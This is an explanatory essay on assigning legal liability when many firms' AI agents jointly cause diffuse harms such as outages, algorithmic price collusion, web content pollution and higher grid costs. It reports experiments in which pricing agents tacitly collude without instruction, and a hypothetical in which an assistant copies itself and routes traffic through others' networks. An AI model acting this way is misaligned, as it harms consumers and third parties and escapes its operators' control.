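# Assigning responsibility when many AI systems jointly produce one diffuse harm

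## What a diffuse harm from many AI systems is

A diffuse harm is one that many contributors produce together and that falls on many victims at once, or on a resource they share. Smog is a familiar example. Courts and legislatures have already had to decide who pays for such harms, as when so many firms made a drug to the same formula that patients could not identify the maker of their pills, and when hundreds of companies filled dumps over decades. The question arises again with AI systems because unconnected firms now run them in the same markets and on the same servers.

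Suppose four hundred companies use a website where programmers store code and run automated tests. Each company runs AI agents there, which are programs that use a language model to plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Every company keeps its agents within the usage limits in its contract. One afternoon, many of the agents happen to be busy at once, the website's database becomes overloaded, and no tests start for three hours. No company broke a rule, and none could have caused the outage alone.

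That case is invented, but something close to it has happened. GitHub (2026), which runs the best-known website of this sort, reported that on August 26 a burst of incoming events, on top of an already high load, overloaded a shared database. Automated jobs failed or started late for almost three hours. The company wrote that its own infrastructure had not kept up with growth, and it blamed no customer or AI agent. But in April its chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, had attributed that growth mainly to AI agents writing software, and had said the company was designing for thirty times its then-current scale. Agents therefore probably supplied a good part of the load in August, though neither post gives a figure for their share.

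A contributor is a firm or person whose AI system added to the harm. Each of the four hundred companies in the hypothetical case is a contributor, and the firm that built the underlying model may be one too. The developer is whoever builds the model, and the operator is whoever deploys a system based on it.

Diffuse harms from AI fall roughly into three kinds, according to what they damage.

- **Markets.** Agents that buy, sell or set prices can push a whole market away from where competition would have left it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe sales agents that each find out that rivals match a price cut and often follow a price rise, until all of them charge well above the competitive level without having exchanged a message.
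- **Information.** A mass of AI outputs, each acceptable alone, can make a shared body of information less reliable or slowly narrow what people read and believe. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, make the argument mostly about one user over many conversations, so it supports the idea of harm by accumulation better than it supports the version with many firms.
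- **Infrastructure.** Agents can together use up the capacity of a server, a power grid or a road. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) gives the example of a hospital ward where monitors, infusion pumps and ventilators from different manufacturers compete for one wireless channel.

### Chains and parallel action

People often confuse two kinds of harm from several AI systems. In the first, a chain, one agent hands a task to another and the result is harmful. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes an agent from Company X that passes work to an agent from Company Y, which calls on an agent from Company Z. The combination causes the damage, and no human chose it, because the coordinating agent selected the others while it was running. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants from arguing that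 the AI acted on its own, but it doesn't settle which of the three companies is responsible. Srinivasan's main remedy is a mandatory record of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received and what it produced.

In the parallel case, there are no handoffs to record. Agents belonging to different operators act at the same time, each on its own task, and their effects combine in a resource they all use. Reid and colleagues describe such agents as coupled through their environment. In one of their examples, a large number of shopping agents all switch to the same energy retailer after a small price cut. The retailer raises its price in response to the surge in demand, the agents all switch to the next-cheapest seller, and the cycle repeats. The agents send each other no messages, so even a perfect message log would be empty. A court would need a record of how much each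 operator's agents demanded and when, and often only the owner of the shared resource has anything like that.

What follows is mainly about the parallel case. Even there, agents that never communicate may still act alike. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) points out that many agents built from one model may interpret a shared message in the same way, which links decisions that look separate. If three hundred of the four hundred companies had built their agents on one developer's model, we could reasonably ask whether they were three hundred contributors or, in part, one.

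### Unknown source and indivisible harm

Suppose forty trading firms run agents that post on financial forums, and one agent posts a false notice that a bank has stopped withdrawals. Depositors lose money. The account no longer exists, and nobody can tell whose agent it was. Only one agent caused the harm, and someone might still learn from a server log which firm ran it. This is the problem of the unknown source. The drug cases belong to it because each patient took a particular firm's pills but could not find out whose.

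The overloaded website is a different problem because the outage is an indivisible harm, meaning it cannot be divided into parts that were each caused by one company. Even with complete logs that time every company's requests to the millisecond, the judge cannot say which company caused the fortieth minute of the outage, because all of them caused it together.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar problem in *Paroline v. United States* (2014). A victim of child abuse sought restitution from one of the many people who possessed images of the abuse. A trial court had awarded her nothing because prosecutors could not show which of her losses she would have avoided without his offense. The Court thought it would be anomalous to deny a remedy to someone harmed by many wrongdoers together merely because none of them caused the harm alone. It also warned that this reasoning, taken too far,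 would make each possessor the cause of the entire harm.

The distinction between an unknown source and an indivisible harm matters for policy as well as for judges. Most technical proposals for AI accountability, including Srinivasan's, aim for better records and verifiable agent identities. Those would go a long way toward identifying an unknown source. They also help with an indivisible harm by showing who took part and how much, but the judge must still choose a rule for dividing the damages. One event can have both problems, as when anonymous accounts flood a forum and nobody knows who ran them or which posts did the damage.

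### Additive and threshold harms

Whether a harm can be divided among its contributors depends a good deal on how the total harm, *H*, grows with the amounts they add, *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on.

An additive harm is proportional to the sum of the contributions: *H* = *k*(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ), where *k* is the harm per unit. Junk messages come close to this if each one takes half a minute of some reader's time. Removing one firm's messages reduces the harm by exactly that firm's part, so each part is well defined, though it may be difficult to measure.

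A threshold harm occurs only when the agents' combined contributions exceed some capacity *C*. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) studies a simple version, in which agents that cannot communicate repeatedly decide whether to take one unit of a limited resource, and overload begins once their combined demand exceeds *C*. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the resource is a server with 20 units of computing power, which five agents use for images, text, video, code and voice. Each agent gets what it requested as long as the requests total 20 units or less. If each requested 5 units, the total would be 25, and the 5 excess units would not belong to any particular agent. Blaming the agent whose request arrived last would make liability depend on a difference of a few milliseconds.

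Whether agents overload a shared service also depends on how much capacity its owner chose to provide. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* reports that overload falls to near zero when the resource is abundant, and the five agents above would have done no harm on a server with 25 units. A defendant will point this out and argue that the owner should have built a bigger server. GitHub's account of its own August outages gives that argument some support.

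Few real harms fit either formula exactly. In an earlier GitHub outage, on August 17, clients whose requests had failed kept retrying, which multiplied the traffic and slowed the recovery. Such a system slows gradually as load rises and then fails sharply, so a contributor's extra thousand requests may do almost no harm when load is light and a great deal when the system is close to failing.

### The ordinary claim

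To win a lawsuit over carelessness, or negligence, the victim has to prove that the defendant owed them a certain standard of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a loss that the law recognizes. Justia's *Torts Cases Outline* lists these elements as duty, breach, causation and damages. In a claim over a defective product, the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, they instead have to prove that a commercial seller sold the product in a defective condition and that the defect caused the injury. Both kinds of claim require proof of causation, which usually starts with the but-for test. An act is a but-for cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

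When there are two defendants, another rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Suppose an overload costs an online pharmacy $100,000, and a court finds that Firm A's agents account for 70 percent of the overload and Firm B's for 30 percent.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. A owes $70,000 and B owes $30,000. If B is bankrupt, the pharmacy does not recover B's $30,000.

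Under joint and several liability, the pharmacy may collect the whole $100,000 from either A or B, but its total recovery cannot exceed the total harm, as Lewis Kornhauser and Richard Revesz note in *Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability*. If A pays everything, A can then bring a contribution claim against B for B's $30,000 share. If B is bankrupt, that claim is worthless and A bears B's share too.

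While both firms can pay, the two rules produce the same result, apart from the cost of the second lawsuit. They differ in who bears the loss when a contributor cannot pay. With four hundred contributors, some tiny, abroad or already dissolved, this difference becomes a large part of the dispute, and a company with a quarter of one percent of the traffic could in principle have to pay all the damages. LSD.Law's dictionary entry *joint and several liability* ties the rule to a single, indivisible harm. Defendants therefore have a strong reason to argue that the harm was additive.

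### Where a diffuse harm defeats the ordinary claim

The first difficulty is that each victim's loss may be too small to sue over. If the three-hour outage cost a million programmers $15 each, the total would be $15 million, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover $15. A class action, a single suit on behalf of everyone affected, can pool the losses, but the class still has to name defendants and prove that they caused the harm. The victims may also have contributed to the harm themselves. Reid and colleagues describe a team of agents that share a daily allowance of calls to an online service. Together they use it up early, and every agent's task stalls, even if that agent made few calls. If the agents belonged to different firms, any firm that sued could face a counterclaim.

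Breach is also hard to prove when every contributor stayed within its limits. A court would normally compare the defendant with a careful firm in the same position, but it is hard to say what that firm would have done. Reid and colleagues argue that a company which configures its agents to limit their use of a shared resource soon loses out to others that do not, and they conclude that limits have to come from rules that bind everyone. If they are right, restraint by one firm would have put it at a disadvantage and done little to protect the victims.

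The but-for test for causation gives strange results for threshold harms. In the earlier example, five agents each request 5 units from a server that can handle 20. Removing any one agent lowers the total to 20, which the server can handle, so each agent is a but-for cause of the whole overload. If a sixth agent also requests 5 units, the total rises to 30, and removing any one agent leaves 25, which is still too much. The overload is now worse, but none of the six agents is a but-for cause of it.

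*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) considers a related case, in which a failure cascades through a network of well-behaved agents. It concludes that there is no proximate cause, meaning no cause direct enough for tort law to attach liability to, and that claims over defective products fit badly where every component worked as specified. This is a sweeping conclusion from security researchers reasoning from worst-case assumptions, and *Paroline* shows that judges do not always stop at the but-for test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious and calls it uncertain whether existing liability rules can cope, partly because responsibility is spread across developers, application builders, deployers and users. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, would rather use causal analysis to design better interventions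 than to assign blame afterwards. A regulator can take that advice, but a judge still has to rule on the plaintiff's claim.

The last obstacle is that some of these harms show up only in population statistics. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues observe that in such cases no individual instance supports a claim. Li and colleagues explain part of the reason for information harms. A dangerous answer can be copied and inspected, but a gradual change in someone's beliefs leaves no comparable trace, and the person already had beliefs and troubles before the conversation. The same problem arises with prices. Suppose pricing agents raise the average rent in a city by 4 percent. A tenant who pays $1,560 cannot show that she would otherwise have paid $1,500. Her landlord might have charged $1,560 anyway because of a new kitchen, while the tenant next door is paying $150 too much.

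## Showing that AI systems together caused the harm

Before a judge can divide a bill among four hundred companies, the claimant has to show that AI systems as a group made things worse than they would otherwise have been, and by roughly how much. Epidemiologists do something similar when they estimate what part of a city's lung cancer comes from smoking, and their measure carries over. The attributable fraction is the part of a harm that would be absent if the AI activity in question were absent:

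*AF* = (*H*ₒ − *H*ₑ) / *H*ₒ

Here *H*ₒ is the harm observed, and *H*ₑ is the baseline, the harm expected without the AI activity.

Suppose volunteers who run an archive of free software paid $12,000 for bandwidth in March. AI crawlers, which are programs that copy web pages to train AI models or answer users' questions, downloaded many of the files. The volunteers estimate that they would have paid $9,000 without the crawlers. The attributable fraction is (12,000 − 9,000) / 12,000, or 25 percent.

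Many published estimates instead give the increase as a percentage of the baseline, which is larger than the attributable fraction. A $3,000 increase over a $9,000 baseline is a 33 percent increase, but only 25 percent of the $12,000 total. If AI activity raises a harm by a proportion *g* over the baseline, the attributable fraction is *g* / (1 + *g*).

### Choosing the baseline

The volunteers have to infer the $9,000 because nobody can observe it. Most disputes about the total will be about how they inferred it.

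The volunteers could compare March with an earlier month. If the archive paid $6,000 in March of the previous year, the fraction is 50 percent. But the number of human visitors also grew, so that figure includes growth the crawlers did not cause. If the volunteers instead compare March with February, when the archive paid $11,600, the fraction is only 3 percent, because the crawlers were already busy in February.

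They could also use a comparison group. Suppose a similar archive blocks crawlers, and its bill rose by half over the year. Applying that growth to $6,000 gives the $9,000 baseline. This works if the two archives are alike and the crawlers that one blocked did not go to the other instead.

Better evidence is sometimes available. When a known formula determines the outcome, as in an auction, an analyst can recalculate the result without the AI demand. A resource owner who can block the AI activity can do so for a week and see whether the harm decreases.

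Choosing a baseline also means deciding what would replace the AI. If landlords stopped using pricing agents, they would still set rents, and some would still raise them when their neighbors did. A baseline of perfect competition would therefore blame the agents for much of what landlords would have done anyway. An average can also understate the harm because, as Li and colleagues point out, it may hide a subgroup that suffered badly.

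Attributable fractions for different causes can add up to more than 100 percent. If an outage needed both heavy agent traffic and a weak database, removing either would have prevented it, so each has an attributable fraction of 100 percent. A defendant who proves that the database was weak therefore does not reduce the fraction attributable to the agent traffic.

### Markets

The baseline is easy to establish in a simulated market because the experimenter can calculate the competitive price. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two simple programs learn by trial and error to set prices against each other. The programs could see past prices but could not exchange messages. They earned 85 percent of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competing firms. With three sellers the figure fell to 64 percent,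 and with four to 56 percent. That decline matters because a diffuse harm may involve dozens of sellers. The programs also needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which gave critics reason to doubt that any real firm would wait that long.

Language models do not need that kind of training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4 into a similar market for 300 rounds. Each agent saw earlier prices and its own results, wrote plans for itself to use later, and was told to seek long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to collude, and they had no way to talk to each other, but prices still settled above the competitive level. When the researchers added a reminder that undercutting a rival usually wins sales, prices fell but stayed above that level. A percentage from the laboratory is a poor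 estimate of the overcharge in any real market if one sentence in a prompt can change it this much.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, found something similar in a simulated financial market. Each trading program had private information about an asset and learned how aggressively to trade on it. The programs earned more than competitive profits without any agreement or communication. In markets with little random trading, they did this by learning to trade less aggressively and to punish a rival that didn't. In noisier markets, they learned poorly and stopped trading aggressively for good after a few unlucky losses. They all profited because they all made this mistake.

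These experiments show that the mechanism is real. They involve a handful of agents in markets that the researchers designed, so a court could use them to establish that such harm is possible, but it would need data from an actual market to quantify it.

The best example comes from German petrol stations, which must report their price changes to the authorities and gained wide access to pricing software in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied the software's effect in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (working paper 2020, journal version 2024). They did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in behavior, such as a station starting to change its prices more often and respond faster to rivals. Because stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't, the researchers also used adoption decisions at each brand's headquarters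 to separate the software's effect from local conditions. In places with two competing stations, margins did not change when only one adopted. When both did, margins rose by 28 percent, according to the 2020 version. The rise began only about a year later, which would fit with the programs needing time to learn.

A 28 percent rise means, by the formula above, that the software accounted for about 22 percent of the observed margin. The margin is a small part of the pump price, so drivers paid only slightly more per liter. The study could estimate the increase because stations adopted the software at different times and the government had recorded every price. The 2024 version extended the finding to areas with three stations, where margins rose only if all three had adopted the software.

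The US Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or a total of $3.8 billion over 2023. The estimate depends on a model of how landlords would have competed without the software. It also concerns landlords who used common software that drew on their private data, the practice behind several antitrust suits, so it provides little evidence about agents that share no data.

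On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. According to the official account by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one investor's program was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, and was set to keep its sales at 9 percent of recent trading volume whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, which made the selling program sell faster.

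Because the crash was so short, the prices just before and after it provide an obvious baseline, and a trader who sold at the bottom can calculate a loss to the dollar. Agreement on the cause took longer. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) found that the high-frequency traders had behaved much as they did on the preceding days. US prosecutors were still identifying contributors five years after the crash. In 2015, they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty the next year.

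### Information

Four recent studies estimate how much of the web AI has written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that regularly copies much of the open web. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses English pages from the same archive. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) covers only newly published sites. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (Axios, 2026) reports the firm Graphite's count of new English articles.

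| Source | Text counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | All pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
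| Axios (Graphite's count) | New English articles since early 2025 | About half |

Much of the spread in the estimates comes from what each study counted. Old pages cannot contain AI text, so any sample that includes them gives a lower share. But the 10 percent and 33 percent estimates both cover English pages in the same archive in the same summer, and both rely mainly on the same detector, an open version of a program called Pangram.

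*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) defines two error rates for AI-text detectors. The false positive rate is the share of human text that a detector labels as AI, and the false negative rate is the share of AI text that it labels as human. Early detectors were notorious for false positives. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test in which seven of them wrongly flagged an average of 61.3 percent of English essays by non-native speakers.

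Newer detectors do much better, though how much depends on the text. Dolezal and colleagues found the commercial version of Pangram perfectly accurate on their test texts of more than 50 words. In a harder test, Visokay and colleagues ran the open version on pages collected before 2022, when almost no AI text existed, so nearly every flag had to be a mistake. It flagged 4.5 percent of pages entirely in English and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on known AI text, it caught about 72 percent of the text in English and 36 percent in other languages.

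Researchers who know a detector's error rates can correct for them. Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of a set of pages, wrongly flags 4.5 percent of human pages, and catches 72.5 percent of AI pages. The true share of AI pages is (20 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), or about 23 percent. Visokay and colleagues extend this correction with separate error rates for different kinds of pages and a second detector for English text. Their margin of error for the overall share is under one percentage point.

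Bestvater and colleagues made no such correction, but that explains little of the gap. The Pew Research Center, which published their work, reports that the detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT. Correcting the 10 percent for that rate, and for the same 72.5 percent detection rate on AI text, raises it only to about 13 percent. The rest of the gap must come from choices such as where each team set the detector's threshold, how it extracted text from a page, and which pages it left out. Visokay and colleagues, for example, dropped every page with fewer than 500 characters of text. A narrow margin of error does not account for these choices, and a defendant's expert would point to the difference between the two studies.

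Even a perfect count would not measure harm. Visokay and colleagues include pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. About four-fifths of the increase since 2021 came from the least connected sites, including small businesses and personal pages. A roofing company that has a chatbot write its home page adds to the total without clearly harming anyone.

Dolezal and colleagues tested for damage directly, which is unusual. They took 33 monthly samples of new websites, extracted factual claims from them, and paid 50 people to check the claims against reliable sources. They found no evidence that AI text was filling the web with falsehoods. The correlation between AI text and false claims across the months was slightly negative and not statistically significant. Three-quarters of the Americans in an accompanying survey nonetheless believed that AI text was making the web less accurate.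 Sites with AI text were also 33 percent more similar to one another in content, by the researchers' measure, and much more cheerful in tone than sites without it.

A claimant who alleges that AI text has spread factual errors widely would currently have to argue against the most direct evidence. I don't think this evidence proves that AI text is harmless, because the samples end in May 2025, a fraudster would not plant a false rumor about a bank on ordinary web pages, and a comparison of 33 months is a crude test. The claim that AI text makes the web more uniform is better supported, but no court has a way to put a monetary value on that harm, and a month-by-month correlation cannot rule out other changes in the web over the same period as the cause.

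### Servers

Website owners keep logs, so they can measure the load on their servers far more directly. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth for images, video and other media had grown by 50 percent since January 2024. It attributed the growth largely to automated programs collecting material for AI models. If these programs caused all of the growth, they accounted for a third of the new total. Bots made up about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to request the same popular pages, which Wikimedia stores on servers near them, whereas crawlers request obscure pages that a central data center has to supply.

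These figures cover all bots, including those run by search engines. Some crawlers are also disguised as human visitors. Wikimedia said later in 2025 that much of an apparent surge in human readers that spring had come from bots built to avoid detection.

Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for open-source software, came closer to a controlled test in 2024. It blocked the crawlers that its network provider had identified as belonging to AI companies, and daily file downloads fell from about 800 gigabytes to 200. That is an attributable fraction of 75 percent, based on a baseline the company observed rather than estimated. The company estimated that the block saved about $1,500 a month. One crawler had earlier downloaded 73 terabytes in a single month, which cost the company more than $5,000.

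A court cannot use a 75 percent share on one site to infer the share on another, so a claim on behalf of thousands of hosts would need many such tests. The sums are also small. Bandwidth is close to an additive harm, with a price per gigabyte, whereas the host of a site that crashed under the load would have to prove the size of a threshold harm.

### The power grid

The most ambitious estimate of a joint total concerns electricity. PJM, the largest US grid operator, serves 13 states and the District of Columbia. It holds auctions in which power plant owners commit to having their plants available in a future year, and customers pay for these commitments through their bills. PJM forecasts peak demand, owners submit offers, and every accepted plant is paid the same price per unit of capacity.

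Because of that single price, a little extra demand can cost a lot. Suppose PJM needs 100 units at $100 each, for a total of $10,000. If five more units of demand push the price to $150, PJM buys 105 units for $15,750. The added load is 5 percent of the baseline demand but accounts for 37 percent of the new bill.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's market, estimates data centers' effect on the cost of an auction by removing their demand from the forecast, recalculating the cost, and subtracting the result from the actual cost. The American Public Power Association describes the work on one auction as a series of such recalculations, each changing a different assumption.

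For the December 2025 auction, which covers the year from mid-2027, the monitor found that data centers had added $6.5 billion, bringing the total to about $16.4 billion. That is a 65.5 percent increase over the baseline, or an attributable fraction of 40 percent of the total. Both percentages have been cited, and they describe the same $6.5 billion. The newest figures come from Joseph Bowring, the firm's president, who told the trade publication Utility Dive in July 2026 that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion, or 38 percent, of the $16.4 billion in the auction PJM had just held. Over four auctions, he put their share at $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent.

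An auction has written rules, so recalculating its outcome is more reliable than guessing what a market would have done, though several factors could change the result.

The greatest weakness is that much of the demand was only a forecast. According to Utility Dive, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for December 2025 came from unbuilt data centers. Customers will pay that money because PJM expected the load, whether or not it arrives. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 megawatts to cover a shortfall, but *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported in November that it might need as little as 630, after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers. Later that month, the monitor and state consumer advocates asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centers out of the forecast (Howland, 2026, *PJM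 urged to delay base capacity auction*). If a forecast was too high, a court would have to ask whether the harm came from the data centers, the companies that announced them, or PJM, which believed the announcements.

A price cap lowers the 40 percent estimate. State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 for the year beginning in 2024 to $269.92 a year later, and then to between $325 and $333.44, where the cap held it. The monitor calculated that the December 2025 auction would have cost $9.9 billion more without the cap. If the price without data centers would have stayed below the cap, which seems likely, they would have accounted for about 62 percent of the uncapped total. Customers did not pay the extra $9.9 billion, so it isn't part of their loss, but the higher share shows that the 40 percent figure partly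 reflects the politics behind the cap.

The cap also raises the same puzzle as the six agents and the overloaded server. While demand is far above supply, removing any single data center would probably leave the price at the cap. Data centers together raised the price a great deal, yet perhaps none of them is a but-for cause of the increase.

One rival explanation comes from the analysts Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), who rebuilt PJM's planning model in *Full of Cold Air* and argue that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm sells data on the data center industry and the grid, so their claim should be treated with some care but not dismissed. They and the monitor could both be right, because the data centers might have raised prices less under a better model, and the errors might have cost less without the data centers. The two sums may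 therefore overlap and should not be added together. PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts by which its forecast peak had risen to data centers, so the monitor's claim about where the new demand came from is well supported.

The share of costs attributed to data centers also depends on which total is used, so a newspaper could truthfully report either 9 percent or 38 percent for the same grid. PJM (2026) warns that the $16.4 billion is not what customers will pay, because some utilities own power plants or have long-term contracts and so avoid the auction price. The auction is also only one part of the cost of electricity. *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (Howland, 2026) gives the monitor's figure for all wholesale costs in the first part of 2026, which was $56.7 billion.

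These figures cover all data center use, including photo storage, film streaming and bank payments, and the monitor does not separate out AI. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, cite a projection by the consultancy McKinsey that AI could take up around 70 percent of the world's data center capacity by 2030, but add that corporate secrecy prevents precise figures. AI's share of the $6.3 billion cannot be calculated as 70 percent, or $4.4 billion, because that percentage is a worldwide projection rather than a measurement of one American grid, and because the price does not rise in proportion to demand, as the example of the 105 units shows. A proper estimate would need the operators' records of what their machines were doing and a rerun of the auction with only the AI demand removed. AI probably does account for most of the recent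 growth in demand, which is what raised the price.

### How much precision a court needs

US courts have long required stronger proof that a loss occurred than of its size. In *Story Parchment Co. v. Paterson Parchment Paper Co.* (1931), the Supreme Court held that once a claimant has proved that it suffered damage, the amount can rest on a reasonable estimate, since a wrongdoer should not benefit from the uncertainty it created. A claim over many AI systems therefore needs solid proof that the group caused some harm, but a rougher estimate of the amount can be enough.

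Only harm to infrastructure regularly meets this standard. A website that blocks AI crawlers for a week can estimate their share of its traffic to within perhaps ten percentage points, allowing for disguised crawlers. For PJM, I would trust the finding that data centers raised prices by billions of dollars, but treat the 38 percent as the middle of a wide range. AI probably accounts for more than half of that, but I am judging from the pattern of growth, and nobody has measured it.

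The total harm to a market can be proved under favorable conditions, such as when a crash lasts only minutes, or when software reaches some towns before others and someone records every price. If every seller in a market adopts AI agents in the same year, no comparison group remains, and the estimate will depend on an economist's model of how the sellers would have competed without the agents.

In the case of information, a claimant can prove that AI text exists in enormous quantities, although estimates from two careful studies of English pages differ by a factor of three. The claimant cannot yet prove a total for the harm. A narrower claim might do better. For instance, the owner of a review site might be able to show how many hours its staff spent removing fake reviews before and after their number surged. That owner would have a baseline and a loss in dollars, but would still need to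 find out whose systems wrote the reviews.

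## Tracing the harm to particular systems and firms

The owner of the review site can state the loss in dollars but has nobody to sue. To find a defendant, the owner must link the action that did the damage to the instance (the running copy of an agent) that took it, the model behind that instance, the operator and the developer.

An investigator could trace a fake review posted from a rented cloud server by starting with the review site's records, which show the account and network address used. The address belongs to the cloud company, whose billing records identify the customer renting the server. That customer is probably the operator, and its own files would show which agent was running and which model it used. The model's name identifies the developer. Each step depends on a different company's records, so the search can end if a single file has been deleted.

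Even complete records would leave some links unclear. In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson asks who counts as a model's creator after someone else has fine-tuned it (trained it further for a new purpose) or merged it with another model. Pearson also describes OpenClaw bots, open-source agents that anyone can run on their own machine with any model. The person running such an agent, its programmers and the model's developer may never have dealt with one another.

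### Agents that copy, split and merge

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a homeowner who lets an AI assistant speed up the internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model, and works with a group of small open-source agents, which use an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been connecting through other people's networks, including a defense contractor's. By then the small agents no longer exist, every company says its system behaved properly, and nobody recognizes the agent that approved the connection.

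Arbel and colleagues separate the problem of "thin" identity, linking an AI's action to the human or company behind it, from that of "thick" identity, dividing AI systems into separate agents that each have stable goals. Thick identity would let the law penalize the agent itself, for instance by taking money it controls.

Agents are hard to identify for six reasons. An agent can run as a swarm of copies. Agents built on different companies' models can work together so closely that no clear boundary separates them. An agent's parts can change one by one, as when the developer updates the model and the user rewrites the instructions, until nothing of the original remains. Some instances last only seconds. A copy may include just the model or also its instructions and memory, so it is hard to say which copy continues the original. Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from the numbers inside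 its model, so an investigator has to infer them from behavior. Operators also have a reason to keep their agents hard to trace, because being traced can expose them to a lawsuit.

A claim for money depends mostly on thin identity. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) points out that under current law an AI system is property and cannot be sued. A judge therefore needs to know who ran the seventeen copies, but not whether they were one agent or seventeen. Thick identity matters for the earlier question about three hundred companies that all use one developer's model. Counting by goals would probably treat their agents as separate, since each works on its own company's task, even though the shared model may lead them all to act alike.

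Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued. Its main AI manager would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to issue limited permissions, such as one that lets a particular AI instance spend up to $100. Each action would carry a digital signature, which a bank or seller could check against a public registry in a fraction of a second. An investigator could then trace the signature to the permission, the manager's key, and finally the A-corp and its owners. Changes of ownership would have to go on the public record, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). Werbach's *Agents, Inc* proposes a registration system for the agents themselves, modeled partly on company registers and the identifiers used for securities.

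An A-corp would work best where the other party has a reason to check credentials, as a lender does. A website that lets anyone read its pages or post a review doesn't check them, so crawlers and fake reviewers could keep operating without an A-corp. Arbel and colleagues expect voluntary adoption to fall short, and they discuss legal mandates.

Limited liability is a bigger problem for diffuse harms. By default, an A-corp's owners would lose only what they had invested in it. Suppose each of the four hundred companies in the website outage ran its agents through an A-corp with $5,000 in assets. Together they could pay $2 million toward a loss of $15 million. Even if investigators had traced every request, the other $13 million would be an orphan share, the portion owed by contributors who are insolvent, dissolved or unidentified. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts could make owners pay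 when an A-corp has too little capital, and that legislators could drop limited liability if it worked badly.

### Records that could help

An agent identifier is a credential that an agent presents with its requests, like a license plate. A cryptographic signature in the identifier proves that someone with a particular key authorized the request, and whoever issued the key knows which firm received it. The signature does not prove that the firm still had sole control of the key, since a thief may have copied it. An operator can also avoid identification by sending requests without an identifier. OpenAI voluntarily began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests in 2025.

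Srinivasan reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and made agent identity a research priority. NIST's concept paper considers how to adapt existing identity standards, which companies already use to control who can log in to what, to systems with many agents. NIST's standards become binding only when a law or contract adopts them, because NIST does not regulate companies. The work should help most where agents need permission to enter, such as on a company's private network, and least with anonymous agents on the open web.

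The handoff logs that Srinivasan wants regulators to require would prove what one agent asked another to do and identify the developer that built each agent. Much of the technology already exists. The open-source project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording agents' actions, and protocols from Anthropic and Google define how agents communicate across companies. But each company usually keeps its own part of the log, so the likely defendants hold the evidence and may routinely delete it before anyone complains.

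Srinivasan also proposes a standard form of agent identity, because even a perfect log is of little use if nobody can connect the agents in it to firms. A second proposal is for legislators to specify how liability divides among developers whose agents combined without human approval. One option is to presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible. That could settle many chain cases, but it wouldn't help when agents act in parallel, because they have no coordinator.

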